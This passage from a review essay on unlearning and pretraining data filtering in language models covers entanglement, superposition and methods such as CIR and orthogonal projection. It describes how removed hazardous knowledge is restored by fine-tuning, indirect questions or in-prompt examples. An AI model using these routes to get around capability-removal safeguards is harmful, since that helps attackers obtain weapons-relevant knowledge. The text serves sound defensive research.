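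Indirect questions may even recover removed knowledge better than direct ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a 2026 benchmark, tried to recover forgotten knowledge after five unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO. On most of the models, questions that required several linked facts recovered more than questions about a single fact. *GONE* (2026) therefore tests unlearning with chains of two and three facts. A developer who tests only direct questions will tend to overestimate how much knowledge was removed.

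### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A model can also pick up a fact during training from documents that never mention it. This is a problem for developers who censor training data, because hints about a hazardous method may remain in descriptions of ordinary laboratory work.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models could piece such hints together. They gave five cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about their distances and directions from known cities, about 5,000 for each code name. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained random errors. The fine-tuned models correctly named the city behind a code name 56% of the time on average, without any distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

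In another test, models saw only the inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic functions and could often write down the function, though they struggled with more complicated functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a similar gap between newer models. GPT-4o could use facts from earlier training to infer which fictitious chatbot had produced a set of examples, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of being able to. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the models may differ in other ways.

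Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that mattered for safety. The training sets in their experiment consisted of thousands of hints about a few unknowns, each with a label to which the model could attach its conclusion. In ordinary training data, the relevant hints are scattered among a vast number of irrelevant documents. The experiment shows that a model can learn a fact even if every statement of it is deleted, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen with facts about a pathogen.

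Combining two separately learned facts proved harder. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), four models, including GPT-4o, learned invented facts and recalled each one perfectly. On questions that required two of these facts, the models did well when they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

That result is especially relevant to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering and so routinely take the step that the models of 2024 could not skip. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) extends RMU to the chain of thought. It has the model reason about hazardous passages, adds that reasoning to the forget set, and uses worked mathematics problems to preserve general reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026) counts unlearning as successful only if the model does not reconstruct forgotten information through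 its reasoning.

A method of this kind learns from reasoning that begins with hazardous text. A derivation that begins with ordinary chemistry may look ordinary for most of its length, so the method might not react until the model has completed most of it.

### Combining skills

Models have more trouble combining skills than combining facts. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. The models performed each operation almost perfectly. Qu then gave them 150 problems that required a sequence of two to four operations, including both kinds. None of the models solved any of these problems, even with 64 attempts at each.

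Qu then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Two of the models still solved nothing, because they never produced a correct solution for the training to strengthen. But after training on 100 worked examples of mixed sequences, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of problems on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. With 300 examples, it solved 75% before reinforcement learning and 99% after.

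The experiment supports the first premise, that a capability rests on precursors. Models that had learned only to move digits scored zero on the mixed problems, both before and after reinforcement learning. When Qu gave these models 300 worked sequences, they used the missing operation in some complete solutions but scored almost zero when asked to perform it alone. After reinforcement learning, they solved between 17% and 40% of the mixed problems. Testing precursors one at a time can therefore mislead, because a model can fail a test of a precursor and still use it as part of a longer task.

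Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on insertions and deletions separately brought little or no improvement on tasks that mixed them, but training on mixed tasks helped. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that models with the component skills needed less than a tenth of the combined training examples to begin generalising.

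A model that retains the component skills can't necessarily combine them, but an attacker who can fine-tune it may need little data to teach it how. The attacker would still need worked examples, which for a weapon may mean having already solved several similar problems. The developer's own training could also teach the model to combine skills it previously used separately, for example through practice on long software or science tasks.

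### The price of blocking every route

An invented example shows how this affects the number of benign tasks a model loses when a dangerous capability is removed. Suppose a model can build a dangerous capability T from precursors A and B, from B and C, or from A and D. A supports 40 benign tasks, B supports 5, C supports 30 and D supports 4, and no task depends on more than one of these precursors.

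To remove T, the developer has to take out at least one precursor from every pair. Removing B breaks two of the pairs and leaves only the pair A and D, where removing D loses far fewer benign tasks than removing A. The least damaging option is therefore to remove B and D, which loses nine benign tasks. Removing A and B would lose 45, and removing A and C would lose 70.

If further training teaches the model to build T from A and C, which it already had but couldn't combine, removing B and D is no longer enough. The lowest-cost solution is then to remove C as well, which brings the cost to 39. The table shows the routes added one by one.

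| Routes to T | Cheapest removal | Benign tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| A+B | B | 5 |
| A+B, B+C | B | 5 |
| A+B, B+C, A+D | B and D | 9 |
| A+B, B+C, A+D, A+C | B, C and D | 39 |

A new route can never reduce the loss of benign uses caused by removal, because whatever blocks the longer list of routes also blocks the shorter one. The loss may stay the same, as when B+C is added to A+B, or it may more than quadruple. It depends on how many routes there are and on whether they share an ingredient that few other tasks need. In the last row of the table, the benign uses of the precursors are the same as before, and only the model's ability to combine A and C has changed. A developer who measured the loss on one model could therefore be badly wrong about its successor, or about the same model after fine-tuning.

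The developer could block some routes before they appear. Removing A and B at the outset would have blocked the fourth route, but the system would have lost 36 more benign tasks than if the developer had removed B and D, and the fourth route might never have appeared.

All of this assumes the developer knows every route. A developer who overlooked A+D would have removed only B, and T would have survived. For this reason, Barez and colleagues expect developers to need several rounds of unlearning, revising the target as they discover new ways a harmful capability can appear.

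### When one hard step is enough

The example treats every route as either open or closed, but a real derivation takes effort, and errors compound. If a derivation has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole derivation succeeds about 12% of the time. If every route also includes a step the model gets right only once in a thousand attempts, success becomes very rare. A developer might then leave most precursors alone and remove only what makes that step easy.

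In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea most directly. They took 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, and used unlearning to suppress a model's recall of one at a time. They then gave the model a programming problem that called for an equally efficient method. The model could run code, receive criticism of its failed solutions and try again, and it had 128 trials for each algorithm.

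Across all trials, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms between them. All 11 were among the 12 that a programming website rated as easier. No model recovered any of the six rated as harder or either of the two without a rating.

Moore's voting algorithm was the exception among the easier ones. It finds the majority item in a list by keeping one candidate and one counter, and none of the models reinvented it. But when the prompt explained the method step by step, they implemented it in 44% to 100% of trials, so they could write the program and were missing one idea.

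Removing these algorithms also did limited damage to the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose average score fell from 55% to 50% on a coding benchmark and from 81% to 77% on competition mathematics. This is good evidence for the objection. The third premise, that someone can rebuild a capability from precursors left in the model, holds only if that person or the model can get past the hardest step.

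Zhao and colleagues point out that unlearning may not have removed the algorithms completely. Some of the recoveries may therefore have been recall rather than reinvention, which makes the failures more striking. But one or two of the failures may reflect difficulty with programming rather than invention, because the models seldom produced a working version of Hierholzer's algorithm even with step-by-step instructions.

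Removing a hard step from a model protects only against people who cannot look it up. Step-by-step instructions raised the average success rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 30% to 73%. An attacker can find a textbook algorithm in minutes and put it in the prompt, so removing an unpublished laboratory technique would be much more effective.

Failure in 128 trials also doesn't mean that success is impossible, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time will occasionally fail 128 times in a row. Reinforcement learning can build on far rarer successes. In Qu's experiment, the one model that improved without worked examples, Gemma-3-1B, had also failed every test problem at first. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved only 6 of 2,000 training problems, with 64 attempts at each. Training nevertheless raised its success rate on the test problems to 48%. Such training requires a quick and reliable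 way to recognise a correct answer, such as running a program to see whether it works. Where the only check is a laboratory experiment, every failure uses up time and materials, so a hard step should offer more protection.

How long a step stays hard is less certain. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which doesn't produce a long chain of thought, recovered 6 of the 20 algorithms, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model of the same size, recovered 10. Zhao and colleagues did not apply unlearning to larger models, so a stronger model might complete a step that all three of theirs failed.

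## What entanglement is and how it is measured

In the invented example of a capability with four precursors, the harm from removing each precursor depended on how many benign tasks relied on it. Nobody has counted these tasks for a real model, and a task can "rely on" a precursor in different senses. A model may have learned two abilities from the same texts, it may use the same parts of the network for both, or the two abilities may be one skill that people use for different purposes.

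### Shared texts, shared weights and shared skills

Entanglement in the data is the easiest kind to picture. A virology textbook might explain how a virus attaches to a cell, which students need to know, and a paragraph later mention which mutations let it attach to the cells of another species. A developer who deletes the whole chapter loses both passages, but can keep the first by deleting only the paragraph about mutations. Removing smaller pieces of text reduces this kind of entanglement, though it takes more work and leaves more room for mistakes.

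Two pieces of knowledge can also be entangled inside the model when they have no need of each other. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, calculated how an unlearning algorithm would change a model's weights to remove the fact that the capital of France is Paris. They compared this with the change that would remove the fact that the capital of Spain is Madrid. If Δ_A and Δ_B are the two changes, each written as one long list of numbers, their cosine similarity is

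cos(Δ_A, Δ_B) = (Δ_A · Δ_B) / (‖Δ_A‖ ‖Δ_B‖).

A similarity of 1 means the two changes point the same way, so removing one fact also removes the other. A similarity of 0 means a small step against one fact leaves the other roughly unchanged. For Paris and Madrid, the similarity was 0.84.

A person can know that Paris is the capital of France without knowing that Madrid is the capital of Spain, or the reverse, and a text can mention either fact alone. The overlap comes from how the model produces its answer. It can become less likely to say "Paris" by losing the fact, by losing the meaning of "capital", or by losing the pattern that an answer follows the word "is". An algorithm designed only to make "Paris" less likely will cause some of all three losses, and the last two also make the model worse at naming Madrid.

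Functional entanglement differs from the other kinds in that a harmful use and a legitimate use need the same skill. For example, a security engineer who wants to patch a program and an attacker who wants to break into it may both ask where it mishandles memory, and the correct answer to both is the same line of code. Even if a developer deleted every text about attacks and had a complete map of the neural network, the two requests would still need the same skill. Better tools can sort texts more finely or find separate directions for Paris and Madrid, but no tool can remove the skill the attacker needs and keep the one the engineer needs, because they are the same skill.

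The developer can still look for the point where the two tasks diverge. The engineer may be finished once the flaw is patched, while the attacker still has to write code that exploits it reliably, so a developer could try to remove the ability to write exploits and leave bug finding alone. Exploit writing also has honest users, such as people who test defences for a living, but fewer than bug finding has.

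The argument's second premise, that dangerous and benign capabilities share precursors, can be true in any of these senses. The fourth premise, that removing the precursors also removes the benign capabilities, is necessarily true only when the entanglement is functional. When the entanglement is in the texts or the weights, the damage to benign capabilities comes from an imprecise removal method, and a more precise one could reduce it.

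### A score for entanglement

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Kairan Zhao, Meghdad Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) proposes an entanglement score to estimate in advance how hard unlearning will be. The score compares how the original model represents the examples it should forget with how it represents those it should keep.

Let *F* be the forget set and *R* the retain set. For each example *i*, the model's internal representation is a list of numbers φ_i, which one can think of as a point in space. Let μ_F and μ_R be the average points of the two sets and μ the average of all the examples together. The score is

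ES = [ average over *R* of ‖φ_i − μ_R‖² + average over *F* of ‖φ_i − μ_F‖² ] / [ ½ ( ‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖² ) ].

The numerator measures how widely each set is scattered around its own centre, and the denominator measures how far apart the centres are. The score is low for two tight, distant clusters and high for two wide clusters with nearly the same centre.

An invented case with one number per example shows how the score can vary. If the forget examples are at 1 and 3 and the retain examples at 7 and 9, the centres are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5. The top is 1 + 1 = 2, the bottom is ½(9 + 9) = 9, and the score is about 0.22. If the retain examples are at 2 and 4 instead, the top is still 2 but the bottom falls to 0.25, so the score rises to 8.

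The experiments used image classifiers, and the forget set was a group of pictures. Unlearning methods fell further short of a model retrained without those pictures when the entanglement score was higher. Pictures that the model had memorised individually were also harder to forget, so entanglement isn't the only source of difficulty.

The score depends on the choice of retain set. Hazardous virology would presumably score low against general Wikipedia text and much higher against ordinary virology. When RMU was applied to Zephyr-7B with Wikipedia as the retain set, it also removed the model's knowledge of harmless virology. A developer who had computed the score only against Wikipedia would have had no warning of this loss.

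The score also depends only on the centres and spread of the two sets. With forget examples at 4 and 6 and retain examples at 1 and 9, both centres are at 5 and the score is infinite, yet a simple rule can separate the two sets. And because the score measures how the model represents examples, it can miss functional entanglement. The model might represent a request to patch a flaw quite differently from a request to exploit it and still use the same skill for both.

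### Superposition and the dispute over neurons

For several years, most researchers who study the insides of neural networks have explained internal entanglement by superposition, in which a network represents concepts as combinations of neurons. If every concept had its own neuron, a layer with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, but combinations can represent more. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how two neurons can represent five concepts. One neuron at 0.5 and the other at 0 means "dog", 1 and 0.5 means "apple", and so on. The concepts can interfere, since "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple". But confusion is rare, because a network with thousands of neurons has room for a great many combinations that barely interfere, and most concepts are absent from any given sentence.

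If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, but the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two terms as synonyms. Its examples of polysemantic neurons include some in image models that respond to unrelated subjects such as "poetry" and "dice".

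Superposition would make deleting neurons a poor way to remove a capability. Concepts would share neurons almost arbitrarily, so deleting the neurons that respond to a toxin could damage the model's understanding of poetry. The developer would first have to separate the concepts, usually by training a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into many more concepts than there are neurons. Any error in that second model would carry over into the removal.

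Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that there is little to untangle in neural networks. He had helped establish the older view that they are entangled. One of the best-known examples supporting that view was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined the neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that round shapes lower its activation.

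Cammarata reports figures from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He says most of what looked like arbitrary mixing is a neuron coming to detect related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

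The 90% figure is imprecise, as Cammarata admits, and varies with how weak a response one counts and what one is willing to call a single job. The newsletter thezvi points out that it is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. That project counted only neurons for which GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half the variation in their behaviour. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL itself. So the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes partly from better tools or a looser standard and partly from newer models.

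Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports a further objection, which matters more for removal. Researchers who understand some of what a neuron does will still struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it, because the neuron may do something else in combination with others. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks.

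If Cammarata is right, a developer could find, inspect and delete the neurons involved in a hazardous subject without using a second model. He also finds that larger networks have neurons that respond to narrower categories, whereas a smaller network might have one neuron for all kinds of car. Internal entanglement might therefore decrease as models grow.

But a neuron with one meaning can still have many uses. The V-shape neuron helps the network recognise both cats and cars, so deleting it would make the network worse at both, however well anyone understands the neuron. Under superposition, deleting a neuron harms unrelated subjects more or less at random. If neurons group related things, as Cammarata believes, deleting one harms the subjects closest to the hazardous concept. For a dual-use subject such as a dangerous pathogen, those include the vaccine research that the developer wants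 to keep.

If Nanda is right, deleting every neuron with a suspicious label might remove much of the capability, but nobody could certify that it was gone. The developer would still need to attack the model to test whether any of the capability remained.

The number of neurons a model uses for each token is a separate difficulty. In November 2026, Curt Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata's released a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), one of the paper's tests kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models had to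 keep to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Someone tracing a capability through a large model may find each neuron easier to interpret but have far more of them to examine. A 2.9% rise in average error is small for ordinary text, but it could hide the loss of rare facts, and the most hazardous facts tend to be rare.

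### Skills that build on other skills

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied entanglement by asking whether a developer could make a model that has one narrow skill and little else. If that were always possible, a model could keep any skill without the general abilities around it, or the dangerous ones.

Their first experiments used an artificial task built from parity problems, in which a network must determine whether the number of ones in a chosen group of bits is odd or even. Simple problems involve one group, while composite problems combine several, so the answer depends on all of them. Networks trained on a broad mixture learned the simple problems first and then the composite ones, with the simple problems serving as a curriculum. Networks trained only on composite problems learned them far more slowly, and some skills were impractical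 to learn without the broad training.

So some narrow skills need a wide base of simpler skills, at least while the network is learning. This supports the first premise. It also shows that dependence runs in one direction, since the simple skills don't need the composite one. A developer who could find a dangerous skill at the top of such a hierarchy could therefore remove it without removing anything else. But the simpler skills that made it quick to learn would remain, so an attacker trying to restore it would start with most of the work done. Removing a skill near the bottom would be harder to reverse, but it would also disable every skill that depends on it.

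Michaud and colleagues then tried to extract narrow skills from general networks by pruning, which means deleting neurons or other components that the chosen skill doesn't need. The skills often weren't confined to a set of components that could be removed. Pruning still worked better than distillation for making narrow models. Additional training that concentrated the wanted skill in fewer components also helped remove unwanted skills.

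Parity problems are an extreme case because a network learns nothing about the answer from getting most of the bits right, so without the simple problems it has almost nothing to learn from. In laboratory biology, partly correct work brings partial success at many steps, so later skills probably depend less on earlier ones, though nobody has measured how much less.

### Erasure in a network small enough to read

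In a large model, researchers can only infer from its behaviour, or from partial probes, whether knowledge has survived unlearning. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks in which they could read it directly from the weights. Their networks have two layers and learn logical formulas such as

(*x*₆ ∧ *x*₁₅ ∧ *x*₁₁ ∧ *x*₁₀) ∨ (*x*₉ ∧ *x*₃ ∧ *x*₀ ∧ *x*₇) ∨ …

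The formula is true if all the variables in at least one pair of brackets are true. Each bracketed clause represents one concept. After training, some neurons detect a clause by having large weights on exactly its variables, while others cancel false detections. One neuron may detect more than one clause.

Kodama and colleagues used three methods to erase one or more clauses, tuned so that the network never detected an erased clause but still detected the others. They then trained the network further and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until it detected the erased clause 80% of the time. The table gives the median for formulas whose clauses share no variables, along with the share of runs that failed to reach 80% within 60 epochs, if any did.

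| Method of erasure | Training on the erased clause | Training on the other clauses only | Training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 37 epochs (54% failed) | 9 epochs |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 14 epochs (17% failed) | 10 epochs |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | all failed | all failed |

The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the clause, then shifts the original network's weights in the opposite direction to the change in the copy's weights. Like gradient ascent, it left the pattern of weights for the clause almost unchanged, although a test of behaviour would have shown perfect erasure. The pattern's direction changed by between 0.000 and 0.017, on a scale where 0 means the same direction as before and 1 means a completely unrelated one. The scale ignores size, so a method that only shrank the weights would also score 0.

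The middle column shows internal entanglement by itself. The clauses share no variables, so knowing one doesn't help in knowing another, and the further training included no examples of the erased clause. The erased clause still came back in 46% of runs after gradient ascent and 83% after the task-vector method, so the cause must be how the network stores the clauses. The same thing may have happened when Łucki and colleagues restored hazardous knowledge with ten unrelated examples.

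Kodama and colleagues also asked whether an erased clause returns because training on the other clauses pulls the weights back, or because any small change to the weights can upset a fragile erasure. They measured what fraction of the weights' movement during recovery lay along the line of their movement during erasure. The fraction was close to 1 in nearly every case. Random drift would give about 0.42 on average for a clause of four variables, so drift is a poor explanation. But the high fraction is at most suggestive evidence of a pull back, because the measure doesn't distinguish moving back along the line from moving further away, and the weights for a clause may tend to rise and fall together whatever the cause.

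Distillation worked much better. The new network learned only from the old one's answers on the permitted clauses, and its weights did not resemble the original pattern. Even training it on the whole original data set, including the erased clause, did not restore that clause, perhaps because the network was already organised around the others. A tiny network may have no capacity left for another clause, whereas a language model with billions of weights has spare capacity, so this last result is the least likely to apply to language models.

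### Methods that spare what is shared

Most unlearning methods damage parts of the model that other capabilities also use, then try to repair them by training on the retain set. Sondej and Yang concluded that this damage is why unlearning is easy to reverse. If an algorithm lowers the model's score on a hazardous fact partly by breaking its concept of an infection, fine-tuning on any biology text repairs the concept, and the fact returns. They found that unlearning achieved before general performance had fallen by 0.1% tended to survive this kind of fine-tuning, while most later unlearning did not.

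Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), therefore tries to avoid the damage altogether. In ordinary training, each token changes a weight matrix by an amount computed from two lists of numbers, the activations *a* that enter that part of the network and the gradients *g* that indicate how its output should change. CIR cleans both lists before using them. It takes the texts to be unlearned, finds the average activation and the directions *p*₁, …, *p*_k in which the activations vary most, and subtracts them:

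*a*_pure = *a*′ − Σ (*a*′ · *p*_i) *p*_i.

Here *a*′ is the activation with its average direction removed, and the gradients are processed the same way. What many texts have in common is probably general, so removing it should leave what is specific to the fact at hand. Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients.

They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on some of the supposedly lost facts and testing it on others, following Deeb and Roger's design. After the attack, the drop in accuracy from CIR was 80 times as large as the drop from the best existing method on the biology questions, and 30 times as large on the cybersecurity questions. CIR reportedly raised the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text by 0.1%.

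Those multiples are large partly because the existing methods achieved almost nothing under attack. CIR's smaller rise in error comes from the set-up, since Sondej and Yang stopped CIR at a 0.1% rise and let the others run to 3%. When held to 0.1%, none of the others lowered accuracy by more than a point. Average error on Wikipedia can also hide a loss of virology knowledge. CIR trained on ordinary biology text as its retain set, which should limit such losses, but the headline figure doesn't test for them.

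Still, the result is evidence against the fourth premise as it applies to facts. The Paris and Madrid facts can be separated if the algorithm correctly identifies what to preserve. The same design makes CIR unsuited to removing general skills, because it would classify a skill that all the hazardous texts share as irrelevant and preserve it.

The 2026 proposal *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* starts from the benign side. The developer collects harmless queries that closely match the hazardous ones, such as requests to check a security patch, and records the activations they produce at a chosen layer. A standard calculation finds the smallest set of directions that accounts for 95% of those activations, measured by squared length. If the columns of a matrix *V* are these directions, then

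*P* = *I* − *V V*ᵀ

removes from any activation the part that lies along them. The developer replaces every intended weight change Δ*W* with Δ*W P*. For a benign activation *h* that lies wholly within the protected directions, *P h* = 0, so the change has no effect on it. One version of the method then finds Δ*W* by training against hazardous text, and another calculates it in a single step.

The protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, leaving plenty of room for changes that avoid them. Stricter protection, covering 99% of the activations from a larger set of queries, left between 27% and 73% of the dimensions free. Benign performance reportedly barely declined, with accuracy of at least 99.6% on matched benign queries. That accuracy is weak evidence of performance on harmless work unlike the queries the developer collected.

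The effect on hazardous performance varied a lot between models. The trained version cut compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% on Gemma-3-4B. The single-step version lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 38.4% to 31.5% on Granite and from 41.1% to 39.1% on Gemma. Granite's margin over blind guessing fell by roughly half, and Gemma's by about an eighth.

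The formula that protects benign work also limits what the method can remove. If a hazardous request produces activations that lie wholly within the protected directions, *P h* is zero for that request too, so no weight change of this form can affect it. The method can act only on what distinguishes the hazardous request from its benign counterpart, and there may be no such difference when the engineer and the attacker want the same line of code.

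It also changes only the last quarter of the network's attention layers, the parts that combine information from different tokens. According to the paper, benign and hazardous requests share much of their structure in the early and middle layers and separate later. Editing late in the network therefore avoids most of the overlap, but it leaves intact what the earlier layers have computed, as in the models where Shone and Dunlap found that the last layers were suppressing a correct answer. On Qwen3.5-4B, placing one example before a hazardous request raised compliance from 1.5% to 15.8%, still well below the original model's 37.4%. Both versions resisted recovery through 100 steps of fine-tuning, whereas ordinary unlearning lost half its effect within 30. However, 100 steps is a short attack, and someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune for longer.

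## Keeping a capability separable from the start

The editing methods described so far start with a model that has learned hazardous and benign material together, so they have to separate the two within shared weights. A developer who expects a particular danger can avoid this problem by leaving the hazardous material out of the training data, or by confining it during training to a part of the network that is easy to delete. A developer can also train a new network on the outputs of an unlearned model, which reproduces the model's behaviour without reusing its weights. Experiments with these approaches provide the strongest evidence against the fifth premise, that clean removal is unavailable.

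### Sorting the training data

Pretraining data can include hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. Developers who want to filter them use a classifier, a small model or program that scores how likely each document is to be hazardous, and remove every document that scores above a threshold. The model being trained learns from any hazardous documents the classifier misses, and it loses useful material when the classifier flags harmless ones. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but removes more harmless documents.

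*Beyond Data Filtering* reports that O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents (its recall), and that 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision). At these rates, if a collection of a million documents contained 10,000 hazardous ones, the classifier would catch 9,800 of them, miss 200, and also flag about 12,500 harmless documents. Many of these would probably be ordinary biology, because a classifier is most likely to wrongly flag texts that resemble hazardous ones.

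In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a test of filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on the same number of filtered documents. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because blind guessing scores 25%, so the margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Filtering caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics, or ordinary biology and chemistry.

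By the guessing formula, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. Both models scored below the 46% that a person could get on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. The unfiltered model therefore had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so the test is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a model that could help an attacker. It does show that a filter can reduce hazardous knowledge more than it reduces knowledge of closely related harmless science, which Chen and colleagues found is what an overly aggressive filter damages most.

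They also found that the best classifier didn't make the best filter. On test documents written by a language model, a large model prompted with a description of the hazard had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96, while a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running the large model over all the data would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after the small one. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer may therefore not know how good a filter is until after paying for the training run.

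O'Brien and colleagues used a cruder filter and achieved more. A language model compiled a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A text search then removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of them, 8.4% of the total. In one version, the trained classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the last 50 billion tokens of training and restored those it judged harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

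The filtered models scored at chance on the WMDP biology questions when the prompt didn't list the answer options, and they showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. These results don't show how much ordinary biology the models lost, but a search for words like "pathogen" must have removed a good deal of harmless text.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents from the training data wastes harmless text, and it can also fail because a model can learn from fragments in the documents that remain. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and trying to preserve knowledge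 of biology.

The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computing. One version of the method lets the model read medical tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. The stricter version also replaces each medical token with a blank, so the model never sees it.

Filtering individual tokens harmed biology knowledge less than filtering whole documents did, at the same level of damage to medical knowledge. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the stricter filter scored around chance on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects held steady. One of the filtered models described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

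Rathi and Radford also express the loss as a slowdown, by calculating how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the filtered model's error on medical text. For the largest model, document filtering made training on medicine about 30 times less efficient, and the stricter token filtering made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. Their models spanned about two orders of magnitude in compute, and a factor of 7,000 is nearly four. The larger figure therefore presumably depends on extending a trend line below the smallest model they trained, which makes it less reliable than the ranking of the two methods.

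The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. A small model improves on medical text mostly by learning how English works, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned English, so more of its further improvement has to come from learning medicine.

Filtering might make a model harder to control in the domain it doesn't know, because, as Barez and colleagues worried, a model ignorant of a hazard might fail to recognise one. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions. On new health questions, the model trained with the stricter token filtering refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more of the ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

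To learn to refuse questions about the filtered subject, a token-filtered model may only have to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. In testing, the filtered model was worse than an unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could learn to refuse every question about dangerous pathogens, but would struggle to answer a vaccine developer while refusing an attacker.

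### The cost of teaching the material again

Fine-tuning can restore a suppressed capability by undoing a small change to the weights. A filtered model should have no such change to undo. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. This quickly defeated circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a trained model's activations when they resemble those for a hazardous subject, but the filtered models learned nothing about that subject.

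Even when the attack used biology text from the forget set, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion the models were trained on in pretraining. An attacker doesn't need to repeat all of pretraining, because the filtered model retains English, general science and the ability to learn from a technical paper.

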